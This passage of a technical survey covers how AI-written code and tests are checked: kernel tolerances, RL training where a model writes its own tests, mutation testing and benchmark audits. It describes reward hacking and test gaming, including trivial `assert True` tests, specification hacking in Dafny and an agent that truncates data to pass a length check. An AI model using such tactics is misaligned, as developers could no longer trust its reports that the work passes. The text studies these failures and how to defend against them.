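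Testers can also change the data. Agarwal and colleagues wrote 12 new problems, and in their first draft, the largest correct value in one problem was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance. After they rescaled the starting values, the largest correct value in every problem was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

### Correct code that stricter checks reject

A stricter tolerance can fail correct programs. When *KernelBench-Verified* tightened the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, GPT-5.5's success rate on single-operation problems fell from 99% to 83%, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 95% to 71%. The paper attributes the drop mainly to kernels that added long sums in a different but valid order. It estimates that rounding alone can produce errors of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁴.

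The stricter rule also raised the average speed of GPT-5.5's accepted kernels from 0.90 to 1.25 times PyTorch's, because the kernels that failed tended to be slow.

For some programs, no single tolerance works. *MKEvolve* (2026) tested an attention block, a part of a language model that combines several operations. An absolute tolerance of 10⁻³ rejected every correct output, while 10⁻² missed two of five bugs. Later operations can reduce an error from an earlier one, so the paper recommends checking each operation separately.

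The other checks can also raise false alarms:

- **Relative error near zero.** Dividing by a correct value of zero is impossible, so Agarwal and colleagues at first replaced very small values with 10⁻¹². Three correct convolutions then appeared to be wrong by a factor of 10¹¹.
- **Unwritten output.** One correct kernel wrote only 50.01% of its output, because the rest of the matrix was supposed to be zero. The check has to compare the share written with the reference's share of nonzero values.
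- **All zeros.** In three KernelBench problems, the operations cancel out and the right answer is always zero. GPT-5.5 recognized this and returned zeros, up to 235 times faster than PyTorch. The *KernelBench-Verified* team removed these problems.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) avoids choosing a tolerance by testing for other faults, such as crashes, ordinary numbers where the reference returns "not a number", and answers that change between runs. In a collection of kernels that had already passed other checks, 39.5% failed these tests. The paper classifies these faults as wrong under any tolerance. That is too strict for answers that change between runs, because a kernel that adds numbers in whatever order its threads finish can vary in the last digits, and many applications can accept that variation.

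### Testing the whole system

How much error is acceptable can depend on where the kernel runs. In *RealisticTritonBench*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) took 31 tasks from real changes to AI software. They put each generated kernel back into that software and measured the accuracy of a complete AI model that used it. On average, only 47.65% of the kernels that passed every unit test preserved the model's accuracy. This figure is imprecise because each model that wrote kernels produced only about a dozen that passed every unit test.

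In one case, a kernel added partial sums in a varying order and rounded them differently from the original. The error in each call was tiny, but it built up over dozens of layers and thousands of generated words, and the model's score on a set of math problems fell. Testing the kernel alone could hardly have revealed the right tolerance, because the same error might be harmless in a smaller model or a shorter answer.

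Measuring the whole system also makes reduced precision harder to exploit, since an agent gains nothing from it if the errors lower the model's accuracy. But this check is slower than comparing two arrays, and it can miss errors that the chosen benchmark doesn't reveal. It also has to tolerate small drops in accuracy, because harmless rounding differences can change a few of the model's answers, and a stricter rule would sometimes reject a correct kernel.

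## What does training reward when one model writes both code and tests?

Good test suites are scarce and expensive, so some researchers train a single model to write both the code and the tests. If the model is rewarded when its code passes its own tests, it can get the full reward by writing `assert True`, which passes whatever the code does. A property such as "the output is a list" works almost as well, and the faulty quicksort satisfies it on every input.

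Reinforcement learning tends to find such shortcuts. The training runs in this section use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or something close to it, which rates each attempt against the others on the same task, as Baronio and colleagues did with GPU kernels. If the model writes meaningful tests in seven of eight attempts and its code fails them, but writes a trivial test in the eighth and passes, training strongly reinforces the trivial test. Once the model writes trivial tests in all eight attempts, the rewards are equal, so every rating is zero and the model learns nothing more about writing code.

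### Self-collusion and Code-A1

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that a model that writes both code and tests can collude with itself if it sees its code while writing the tests, by writing trivial tests for easy rewards. If it sees only the problem description, they argue, its tests are generic and miss bugs specific to the code.

Code-A1 therefore trains two models with opposed rewards. The coder earns more when its program passes tests, and the tester, which can read the program, earns more when the program fails. Let P_new be the program's average pass rate on the new tests, P_old its pass rate on stored tests that earlier programs failed, and V the share of the tester's tests that are valid. The rewards are

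R_code = (P_old + P_new) / 2

R_test = αV + (1 − α)(P_old − P_new + 1) / 2.

If a problem has no stored failures, R_code equals P_new, and the last part of R_test becomes (1 − α)(1 − P_new). The researchers set α to 0.5.

Suppose a tester writes five valid tests for a new problem. If the program passes all five, the coder earns 1 and the tester 0.5. If it fails two, the coder earns 0.6 and the tester 0.7, so a separate tester gains by finding the failures. But one model that collected both rewards would earn 1.5 when the program passes every test and only 1.3 when it fails two, so it would do better to write easy tests.

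The sum of the code and test rewards matters only if training credits both to the same answer. GRPO can score programs and tests in separate groups, so that a lenient test gets no credit for the program that passes it. The incentive to collude therefore depends on how the training is set up.

Wang and colleagues assumed self-collusion but did not measure it. The single model in their comparison was never shown its own code when it wrote tests, so it could not collude in this way. The closest evidence comes from a Code-A1 run with α = 1, which rewarded the tester only for valid tests, and the tester converged on trivial ones. This shows that training leads to trivial tests when they earn high reward, but the tester was a separate model whose reward did not depend on the coder's success.

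Code-A1 also needs a correct solution to every training problem. Each test must consist of a function call and an expected answer, and the system runs the call on the correct solution. It discards calls that crash or repeat an earlier one and replaces wrong expected answers with the right ones. The tester is in effect choosing inputs for a differential check against a trusted reference. `assert True` doesn't fit the required format, so the tester can weaken its tests only by choosing easy inputs.

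The table gives average scores on three programming benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Model size | Before training | Trained on existing tests | One model in both roles | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| 3 billion | 60.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| 7 billion | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

Code-A1 scored highest at every model size, but its lead over the single model was at most 1.5 points. Access to the code seems to matter more than having two models. When Wang and colleagues hid the code from the tester, the score at the smallest size fell to 55.0%, slightly below the single model's.

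One of their examples shows how access to the code can help the tester find bugs. The task was to find all distinct triplets in a list that add up to a target. The coder's program returned some triplets twice when the list contained repeated numbers, and the existing tests missed this. After training, the tester wrote inputs such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the bug.

### Permissive collapse and CoVer

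Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, use the term "permissiveness collapse" for a model's drift toward tests that accept everything. Their system, CoVer, trains one model to write both code and tests but rewards each differently. A program's reward is the share of trusted, existing tests that it passes. Tests the model wrote itself don't affect that reward, so the model can't raise its coding score by writing weak ones.

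A test earns a reward for telling good programs from bad ones. CoVer runs it on 16 programs and calculates the mutual information between the test's results and the programs' correctness. Mutual information measures how much the result of a test tells us about whether a program is right. If e is the result, v is the correctness and p is the share of programs with those values, then

I = Σ p(e, v) log₂ [p(e, v) / (p(e) p(v))],

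where the sum runs over every combination of e and v that occurs.

Take four sorting programs, two correct and two that drop repeated elements like the faulty quicksort.

| Test | Correct programs | Faulty programs | Mutual information | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3] | Both pass | Both pass | 0 bits | 0 |
| [0, 0] gives [0, 0] | Both pass | Both fail | 1 bit | 1 bit |
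| [0, 0] gives [0] | Both fail | Both pass | 1 bit | 0 |

The first test always passes, so p(e) is 1, and every fraction in the formula equals 1 and has a logarithm of 0. With the second test, only two combinations occur, "pass and correct" and "fail and faulty", each for half of the programs. Each contributes ½ log₂ [½ / (½ × ½)], or half a bit.

The third test is wrong, but it separates the programs just as well as the second, so its mutual information is also 1 bit. CoVer therefore adds a gate that allows a reward only if a test's results have a positive covariance with correctness, meaning that better programs tend to pass the test. The third test's covariance is negative, so its reward is 0.

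The same calculation would work for properties. "The output is sorted" would score 0 bits because it holds for all four programs, while "the output has the same elements as the input, counting repeats" would score 1 bit.

In practice, CoVer measures a program's correctness as the share of trusted tests it passes, rather than as simply right or wrong, because early in training almost no program passes all of them. Nunez and Najafirad say that this estimate needs no correction for small samples, but it can reward a test too much. Suppose four programs pass 0%, 30%, 60% and 100% of the trusted tests. Because all four scores differ, a program's score fully determines its result on any test. A test that passes only the 30% and 100% programs therefore gets a full bit, the same as a test that passes only the 60% and 100% programs.

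In the paper's example of this effect, a test earned 0.685 when all eight correct programs and one of eight incorrect ones passed it. That equals 0.99 bits if the calculation used natural logarithms, as the figure suggests. Counting each program as right or wrong would give only 0.72 bits.

CoVer raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five benchmarks from 30.2% to 35.9%. The same model trained only to write code scored 33.5%. Rewarding tests by pass rate instead of information gave a score of 33.9%, so the choice of reward made a difference of about two points. Two independent CoVer runs differed by 0.6 points.

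The lower score is consistent with permissive collapse but doesn't establish it, because Nunez and Najafirad don't report how many tests became trivial. They also define the pass-rate reward in two ways. In the main text, a test earns 1 if all correct programs pass it, but in the appendix it earns the share of all programs that pass it.

CoVer also gives no reward to a test for a bug that every sampled program shares. If all four sorting programs dropped repeats, they would all fail the test on [0, 0], and the test would earn nothing. After training, 86.8% of the programs for new problems that passed all 16 of the model's tests were correct. In one training example, a program made two arrays share memory when it should have copied one to the other. It failed four of eight trusted tests but passed all 16 generated ones, because none of the generated tests copied an array, changed one version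 and then read the other.

### Weak specifications in Dafny

The clearest measurement of permissive collapse comes from formal verification. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write specifications for Dafny programs. At first, the reward depended only on whether the result compiled and whether Dafny could verify it. The verification rate rose, but the share of specifications at least as strong as a reference specification kept falling. The model left out clauses that were hard to prove and wrote trivial ones.

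Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specifications that accept every input the reference accepts and guarantee at least as much about the output. "The output is sorted" would not earn this reward if the reference also required the output to contain the same elements as the input. The change stopped the decline in quality and slightly reduced the verification rate. The references may also be too weak, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them and Dafny checked only that the code satisfied them.

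A model can also benefit from weak specifications that it didn't write. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Dafny programs for fixed specifications, using tasks from the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues. A verified program earned a reward of 1, and one that only compiled earned 0.1. Programs that changed the specification or used statements such as `assume false` earned nothing. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

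Tan then looked at the model's answers to five held-out tasks and found what he calls specification hacking. In one task, the specification required only that the result be at least zero. The model wrote `result := 0`, which Dafny accepted, although the description asked for a real calculation. In another, about the remaining area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

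The first program is wrong, but the second gives the right output and is a reasonable solution unless the task was to work out the formula independently. Neither is self-collusion, because the model did not control the specifications. Five tasks are also too few to show how much of the improvement came from hacking.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate tasks from the whole benchmark for difficulty, faithfulness to the description and leaked answers. This filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. In a new run on them, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The gap between this peak and the earlier, higher one doesn't measure how much of the earlier reward came from hacking, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the new run used a different answer format. A later version that showed the model Dafny's error messages and allowed up to four attempts raised the share of verified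 programs from 9.7% to 31.1%.

### Training and testing without trusted answers

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write both code and tests, without trusted tests or solutions. The model writes several programs and tests for each problem and runs every program on every test. A selection rule then uses the pattern of passes to choose the programs most likely to be correct.

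A test earns 1 point if a program from the chosen group passes it. Because `assert True` would earn that point every time, Fan and colleagues add a bonus for the share of mutants (deliberately faulty copies of the program) that the test rejects. The maximum bonus grows from 1 point to 1.5 during training. A test that earns the first point and rejects every mutant therefore scores 2 at the start of training and 2.5 at the end, while a trivial test never scores more than 1.

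The bonus discourages trivial tests but not wrong ones. If the selection rule chose the faulty quicksort, the test "[0, 0] gives [0]" would earn the first point and could also catch many mutants. Fan and colleagues also found that fixed selection rules became less reliable as training changed the model, a problem they call selector drift. Adjusting the rule with ten labeled problems increased a 7-billion-parameter model's relative improvement in code generation from 14.5% to 21.6%.

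Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSPlay*, do no training at all. For each new problem, their system has a model write 16 programs and 16 tests, then improves both for up to five rounds. To reduce wrong tests at the start, it asks the model for each expected answer four times and keeps the test only if at least three answers agree. Each round has four steps:

1. It replaces programs that fail every test.
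2. It finds the test that the fewest programs pass, ignoring tests that none pass. The test and those programs may share an error, so the model writes a new test that avoids the same pattern.
3. It finds the test that the most programs pass, ignoring tests that all pass, and has the model repair the programs that fail it.
4. It replaces tests that either every program or no program passes.

If several programs tie at the end, the system runs them on new random inputs and picks one from the largest group with matching outputs.

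On four benchmarks, CoSPlay raised the accuracy of the final programs from 22.1% to 33.2% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The share of tests with correct answers rose from 14.6% to 78.3%. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, a CURE model of the same size reached 32.9% program accuracy. CURE trains one model to write both code and tests, using trusted tests for about 4,500 problems.

CoSPlay works only if correct programs tend to pass more of the generated tests than wrong ones do. Hu and colleagues warn that this can fail when the model is too weak for the problems. It can also fail when most programs share a mistake. Suppose 13 of 16 sorting programs wrongly drop repeated values. Only three pass the test "[0, 0] gives [0, 0]", so step 2 could flag that test as suspicious and replace it, even though it exposes the bug. If several of the 13 tied for first place, the final vote could favor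 them too. Because CoSPlay doesn't train the model on the results, such an error affects only that answer.

### How much the methods depend on trusted material

A training method that needs no correct solutions can still depend on correct tests. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, gives CURE as an example. CURE's main version needs no reference code, but it uses trusted tests to set the rewards for both writing code and writing tests.

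| Method | Trusted material it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code-A1 | A correct solution to every training problem | The tester chooses easy inputs |
| CoVer | Tests for every training problem | No reward for catching a bug that all programs share |
| CURE | Tests for every training problem | The trusted tests miss a bug |
| Re:Form, with the added reward | A reference specification for every program | The reference is too weak |
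| Tan's Dafny runs | A specification for every task | The specification is weak or contains the answer |
| ZeroCoder | None, or ten labeled problems | Training rewards an error that most programs share |
| CoSPlay | None, and no training | The final vote picks a shared error |

The methods that protect best against trivial tests need a trusted answer for every problem. When those answers are available, the model's own tests add fairly little, about 2.4 points for CoVer over training only on code. ZeroCoder and CoSPlay save the most human work, but their safeguards rely on agreement, which is weak evidence when one model wrote both the code and the tests.

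### A training run with property-based rewards

*Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026) describes a rare training run whose reward includes property-based tests. The run trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to use 12 largely unfamiliar software libraries. The main part of the reward was 0.3 for code that stopped with an error, 0.7 for output of the right type and 1 for passing the property tests. The model also earned smaller bonuses for concise code and for giving the same output as other attempts.

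A program, not the model, derived the properties from the libraries' type annotations, which state what kind of data a function takes and returns, and from assertions in the source code. The properties check, for example, that the output has the right type and that repeated runs agree. These two checks alone would accept the faulty quicksort, which always returns a list of integers and gives the same answer each time.

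Kadam regraded 9,509 solutions that had passed the properties, this time comparing their outputs with those of a reference. This model wrote 5,042 of the solutions, and a comparison model trained with ordinary GRPO wrote the other 4,467.

| Task | Solutions that passed the properties and matched the reference |
|---|---|
| One library call | 95.4% |
| Two to four calls | 88.5% |
| Full program | 76.6% |
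| All tasks | 91.2% |

Nearly a quarter of the full programs that passed the properties therefore gave a different output from the reference. Programs with ordinary bugs can also pass weak checks, so this doesn't show that the models had learned to exploit the properties. Kadam also tested the models on 132 tasks from the libraries' official tutorials, comparing their outputs with a reference. The main model's success rate was 61.4% on the original tasks with property tests and 51.8% on the tutorials. The untrained model's rate fell from 28.5% to 21.4%, a larger drop in relative terms. If training had mainly taught the main model to exploit the properties, its rate should have fallen proportionally more than the untrained model's.

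No published training run appears to have rewarded a model for satisfying properties that it wrote itself. Code-A1 can't do this in its current form because it accepts only tests that specify an exact input and answer. Allowing properties would weaken its protection against trivial tests. A correct solution satisfies "the output is a list" as well as useful properties, so checking properties against that solution would remove false ones but not trivial ones.

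## How can the checks themselves be tested?

A developer who receives a passing test suite from an agent still has to find out whether the tests could have failed. Meta-checks, or checks on the tests themselves, help with this. Each kind finds a different fault, so a test can do well on one and badly on another.

| Meta-check | What the tester does | Fault it could find in a quicksort test |
|---|---|---|
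| Wrong programs | Runs the test on programs that are known to be wrong | A property that accepts lost duplicates |
| Correct programs | Runs the test on programs that are known to be right | A rule that a correct sort breaks |
| Reach | Records whether inputs get to the code and the assertion | An early return before quicksort runs |
| Generator statistics | Counts how often each kind of input occurs | A generator that never repeats a number |
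| Discard count | Compares rejected inputs with accepted ones | A filter that removes every list with a repeat |
| Pattern search | Searches the test's code for weak assertions | An exception handler that hides the failure |

### Four wrong sorting programs

Many tools make mutants, which are deliberately faulty copies of a program, by applying simple rules such as replacing one comparison with another. For example, a correct quicksort collects the larger elements by keeping every v with `v >= pivot`. Changing `>=` to `>` produces the faulty version that loses duplicates.

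A test kills a mutant if it fails on it. Some mutants are equivalent, which means that they behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. If a suite kills K of M mutants and E of them are equivalent, then

mutation score = K / (M − E).

The table shows the results of three tests on four wrong sorting programs. The broad generator draws lists of five digits, and about 70% of these lists contain a repeated digit. The duplicate-free generator draws lists of five different digits.

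| Wrong program | "Sorted" alone, broad generator | Both properties, duplicate-free generator | Both properties, broad generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns its input unchanged | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Always returns an empty list | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Loses duplicates | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Sorts in reverse order | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Mutation score | 50% | 75% | 100% |

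A tester can use a surviving mutant to find the weak part of a test. For example, the mutant that drops duplicates returns [0] when given [0, 0]. If the properties accept that output, they are too weak. If they reject it, the fault is in the generator, which never produced a list with duplicates.

The score also depends on the choice of mutants. Without the program that loses duplicates, the test with the duplicate-free generator would score 100%.

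Mutants can reveal weak tests even when the program is correct. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) evaluated agents on three services that keep data between requests, using 46 deliberate faults. The agents' programs were correct, but their tests missed subtle interactions. A separate agent with a fresh context wrote tests that caught more of the faults, though in rare cases its tests required the wrong behavior.

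### Programs that the tests should accept

A test that always fails kills every mutant, so testers also need to run their tests on a correct program, as PBT-Bench does with its repaired libraries. For ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues ran each test several times on the original program and discarded any test that failed even once.

A correct program matters most when the agent's own code may be wrong. If a tool makes mutants from a faulty quicksort and the test compares them with a copy of that quicksort, the test kills every mutant whose output differs on a generated list. It can therefore get a perfect score even though it accepts the faulty code, and only a correct quicksort would expose the flaw.

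Mutation testing has a related problem, according to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026). Like the regression tools described earlier, it keeps only tests that pass on the existing code, so it leaves out any that reveal a bug there. For the faulty quicksort, that would remove the check for lost elements and keep the weaker check that the output is sorted. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen studied more than 100,000 tests by 11 models and concluded that mutation scores can help compare models when the code is probably correct and the goal is to catch future mistakes. They consider the method inapplicable when the code may already be wrong.

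One correct program may not be enough to check a test, because the test can require a detail that only that program has. Suppose a function sorts employees by age, and the specification doesn't say how to order people of the same age. A test that compares results with one program's stored output would reject correct programs that order ties differently. Running the test on one of those programs would expose the mistake.

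### Mutation scores for model-written properties

*Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (Wahid, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) used mutants to compare properties written by models with those written by people. Solidity is a language for writing smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, where bugs are hard to fix after release. Three models wrote properties for Solady, a library of Solidity utilities. The researchers set aside properties that would not run or that failed on the original code, then applied 44 kinds of mutation.

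The best combination was Gemini 1.5 Pro with three prompts in sequence. The model explained each function, described properties in English and then turned them into code.

| Contract | Human-written properties | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 31.75% | 25.99% |
| LibBit | 74.83% | 74.34% |
| LibBitMap | 80.60% | 28.19% |
| DynamicBuffer | 61.36% | 1.16% |
| SignatureCheckerLib | 8.33% | 62.50% |

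The averages are close, but the scores for individual contracts often are not. Many combinations of model and contract produced no usable properties, so the averages may not cover the same contracts. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

A test suite can score well overall even if one of its properties is useless. With a simpler prompt, Gemini wrote a suite for LibBit that killed 69.74% of the mutants. One of its properties checks `reverseBytes`, which reverses the order of the bytes in a number. For every input except zero, the property compares the function's output with a second call to the same function, so it can't detect a wrong answer. Gemini had also written a useful test of `reverseBytes` with four expected values, but the researchers excluded it because one of the values was wrong.

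### Reach and coverage

Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, can show that a suite is inadequate but not that it is good. ProgramBench's tests for the documentation tool Doxygen run only 13% of its lines, so they can't catch bugs in the other 87%. Sorting the single list [4, 0, 9] runs every line of the faulty quicksort, but the output is correct, so a test with only that list would miss the bug.

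Keles and colleagues built Etna, a platform for comparing input generators, and measured the generators with mutants instead of coverage because higher coverage does not always mean finding more bugs. They selected the mutants by hand and made sure that each one breaks at least one property, which rules out equivalent mutants. A generator succeeds only if it exposes the mutant within 60 seconds in all ten runs. In the Haskell experiments, a handwritten generator that produces only valid inputs succeeded on all 167 mutant-property pairs, while one derived automatically from the data types failed on 43.

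The mutants also showed that larger inputs can make a test less likely to find a fault. One mutant deletes an entry from a search tree only if the entry is at the top. The property deletes two entries in both orders and checks that the results match. It exposes the fault only if one entry is at the top and the other moves there after the first deletion, which becomes less likely as the tree grows. Another experiment revealed a bug in the testing tool FuzzChick that had been filling its input pool with uninteresting inputs.

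Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, check reach more directly. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes and memory errors. To fuzz a library, a programmer writes a harness, a short program that turns raw bytes into calls to the library. The researchers' system, QuartetFuzz, has an agent read a harness, look for likely mistakes and write inputs that would expose them. It can run each input in two ways:

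- **Reach check.** A debugger records whether the input gets to the intended library function and which functions run.
- **Run check.** The harness runs with tools that detect memory errors. If they report one, the agent decides whether the harness or the library is at fault.

Sheng and colleagues used QuartetFuzz to audit 586 harnesses from 70 projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Experienced developers had written these harnesses, and many had run for years. The audit found 53 violations. Maintainers have confirmed 45 of them and fixed 35. The researchers withdrew one further report after a maintainer explained that the library already handled the case.

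Some of the harnesses had tested very little. Repairing one for OpenCV, an image-processing library, increased its coverage in a one-minute run almost elevenfold. Another, for the encryption library OpenSSL, called functions in the wrong order. Once repaired, it exposed a memory error that had been in OpenSSL for more than 25 years.

The audit may have missed some faults, because QuartetFuzz treated a suspected fault as a false alarm if it could not repair the harness in five attempts without reducing its coverage. Nothing suggests that anyone wrote these harnesses to hide bugs, so the audit shows how often honest testers make such mistakes.

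### How often the required inputs occur

A reach check, which confirms that generated inputs reach the function under test, would catch a quicksort test that returns before calling the function, but not a generator that never puts repeated elements in a list, because every list still reaches quicksort. Counting the lists with repeated elements that reach the assertion would reveal this gap.

QuickCheck lets a tester require that a minimum share of the test inputs be of a certain kind, for instance that at least half of the lists contain a repeated element. If too few do, QuickCheck normally prints a warning. In a stricter mode, it draws as many inputs as it needs to determine with high confidence whether the requirement is met, and fails the test if it isn't. Hypothesis can report how often a labeled event occurs, but the tester has to judge whether that is often enough.

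For lists of five digits, requiring at least 50% to contain a repeat would work well. An unbiased generator produces a repeat in about 70 of 100 lists on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6, so it would almost never fall below 50. A duplicate-free generator would always score zero. Rare cases need longer runs, because 100 inputs may well contain none of them.

Filtering can distort the mix of inputs too. Five different numbers in random order have a 1 in 120 chance of being sorted, while an empty list or a list of one number is always sorted. A test that discards unsorted lists will therefore run mostly on very short ones. Discard counts help reveal this, but Keles and colleagues note that QuickCheck for Rust and RackCheck, a tool for the language Racket, don't report them.

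Generator statistics cover only the classes of input the tester thought of. If a sorting function lost only the third copy of a number, an agent could meet the 50% requirement and still hide the bug by using lists with at most two copies of any number. Nobody appears to have observed this tactic.

### ProgramBench's filters

An agent wrote most of ProgramBench's 248,853 tests, and Yang and colleagues combined several meta-checks to remove weak ones. A linter, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns, applied 21 rules. It flagged many kinds of vacuous pass, including tests without assertions, `assert True`, exception handlers that hide failures, and assertions in a branch that may never run. It also flagged weak assertions, such as one that checks only whether the program exited without an error. The agent then had to revise the flagged tests.

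The researchers also ran the tests on a trivially wrong dummy program. The quality checks reduced the share of a task's tests that the dummy passed from an average of 18.5% to 3.7%, and the researchers deleted the tests it still passed. The stricter tests lowered the pass rates of four leading models by 20 to 30 percentage points but did not change their ranking.

One linter rule would flag the quicksort test's first assertion because `all()` is true for an empty list. The better fix is the second property, which compares the output's elements with the input's. Requiring a nonempty result would reject a correct sort of an empty list.

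These filters would probably still accept a test that checks that the output is sorted and compares the elements as sets, because the test uses an ordinary equality check and rejects a dummy that returns nothing. A mutant that drops duplicates would expose the weakness by passing the test.

### Limits of mutation scores

Equivalent mutants make the score uncertain. A quicksort that uses the last element as the pivot instead of the first returns the same result for every list of integers, so no test of its output can kill it. No general method can identify all such mutants. If ten of 100 mutants are equivalent and a suite kills 81, its score is 90% if the tester recognizes and excludes all ten, and 81% if the tester recognizes none. Wahid and colleagues define their score as a share of non-equivalent mutants, but the formula in their case study divides by all mutants.

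Running many mutants also takes time. A one-minute test suite would take almost 17 hours on 1,000 mutants, though testers can shorten this by running mutants in parallel and stopping each run at the first failure.

Mutants may not resemble real bugs. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) present SMART in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*. SMART shows a language model similar bugs from a collection of 130,000 real ones before the model writes each mutant. On 1,991 real Java bugs, the researchers measured how often the tests that reveal a bug also detect the mutants. The rate was 92.61% for SMART, compared with 57.86% and 31.99% for two earlier language-model tools.

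They also compared the sets of tests that fail on each mutant and on the real bug. If F_m and F_b are those sets, the similarity is

|F_m ∩ F_b| / √(|F_m| × |F_b|).

If four tests fail on the mutant, nine fail on the bug, and three fail on both, the similarity is 3/√(4 × 9), or 0.5. SMART's average was 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the better of the earlier tools, so even SMART's mutants often fail different tests from the real bug.

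An agent that knows the mutants can write tests just for them. A single test, that sorting [1, 0, 0] gives [0, 0, 1], catches all four wrong sorting programs. The mutation score is then 100%, but a program that hardcodes this one answer also passes.

Agents have not been caught fitting tests to known mutants to hide their own faults, but some tools use mutants to guide the tests a model writes. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) describes one such tool, MutGen. This is a sensible way to improve tests, but scoring them fairly then requires mutants that were not used to write them.

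A tester can also have a model write new mutants against the finished tests. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) gives a model a correct solution and its basic tests, then asks for faulty versions that evade those tests. A much larger test suite checks whether the versions that pass are wrong. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) alternates between one model writing tests and another writing mutants. Its system, AdverTest, did better than earlier tools on real defects.

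### Audits by language models

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits solutions that have already passed a benchmark's tests. An agent lists the requirements in the task description and looks for any that each solution may violate. It then writes a test that the solution fails and the benchmark's reference solution passes. A second agent rejects the test if it checks for something the description does not require. *TESTJACK* refutes a solution only if at least one of these tests survives the review.

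| Benchmark | Solutions that passed | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% |

Some of the refuted solutions were blatant hacks. In one DeepSWE task, the tests required compressed data to be shorter than a baseline. An agent cut off the end of the data to make it short enough, so it no longer decompressed. Decompressing the data and comparing the result with the original would have exposed this.

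Other refuted solutions look like ordinary omissions. In a task for the music server Navidrome, GPT-5.6 Sol added a field for image paths but did not create the database column to store them. The only graded test checked whether the program collected the image's filename.

Yao and colleagues compared TestJack with SWE-ABS, which makes test suites stricter in advance by adding tests that reject mutants of the reference solution. On three of the benchmarks, SWE-ABS caught only 9.9% of the solutions that TestJack refuted.

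TestJack can also be wrong, especially when a task description is ambiguous. One DeepSWE task required a flag that shows whether a log display is following the newest entries, but the description did not define the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. All 30 audited solutions followed a different reading from the reference and failed a generated test. If the description doesn't state a requirement and more than half of the models miss it, TestJack attributes the failure to the description and does not refute the solutions.

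Under that rule, a real mistake may not count as one if most models make it. If a task described sorting without mentioning duplicates, and most models dropped them, TestJack would treat the requirement to keep them as ambiguous. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may skip clear requirements.

A cheaper version audits a few solutions per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It found 72.4% of the solutions that the full audit refuted, at 15.4% of the cost. But the full audit refuted only 49.2% of the solutions that the cheaper version refuted. Yao and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous descriptions, since the cheaper version doesn't review each failure when it applies one solution's test to the others. Models run both audits, so these figures show how often the audits agree but not how accurate either one is.

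TestJack also depends on the reference solution. It discards any test that the reference fails, so it can't catch a solution that omits a required feature if the reference omits it too.

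## Who should control each part of the check?

Measuring how well a test suite catches wrong programs is of little use if the agent can edit the suite afterwards. For each part of the check, a developer can give the agent full control, let it propose changes that another party must approve, or leave the part to the grader, which runs the final scoring where the agent can't interfere. The table uses hypothetical examples to compare these arrangements for the quicksort.

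| Part | The agent controls it | Another party approves changes | The grader controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | The agent can keep only "sorted" | Stops deletions that the reviewer notices, but takes review time | Stops all edits, but a wrong rule rejects correct code |
| Generator | It can forbid repeats | Stops an obvious `unique=True`, but subtle gaps are easy to miss | Stops narrowing, but someone else must know which inputs matter |
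| Runner | It can test one input or report a false pass | Stops changed settings, but not tampering while the tests run | Stops both, but needs a separate environment |
| Reference | It can substitute the faulty quicksort | Stops substitution, but a new reference may share the agent's mistake | Stops substitution, but needs a trusted program |
| Comparator | It can compare lists as sets | Stops obvious loosening, but a bad tolerance can look reasonable | Stops loosening, but too strict a rule rejects correct code |

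Letting the agent control the check takes the least effort but stops none of these tactics. It still makes sense during development, when an agent may need to run only ten inputs or repeat one seed. Those settings do no harm if the grader uses its own runner to compute the score.

Properties need to change more often because new features need new ones. Adding a property is safer than replacing one, because the old properties still reject every program they rejected before. A bad addition can still reject correct code, as "each value appears once" would when duplicates are valid. A grader could therefore accept new properties after a light review, keep running the old ones, and require full approval to remove any.

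New generators are equally safe only if they have their own tests. Suppose one input in a hundred triggers a bug, and the agent's new generator replaces half of an existing test's inputs with harmless ones. The chance that a run of 100 inputs catches the bug falls from 63% to 39%.

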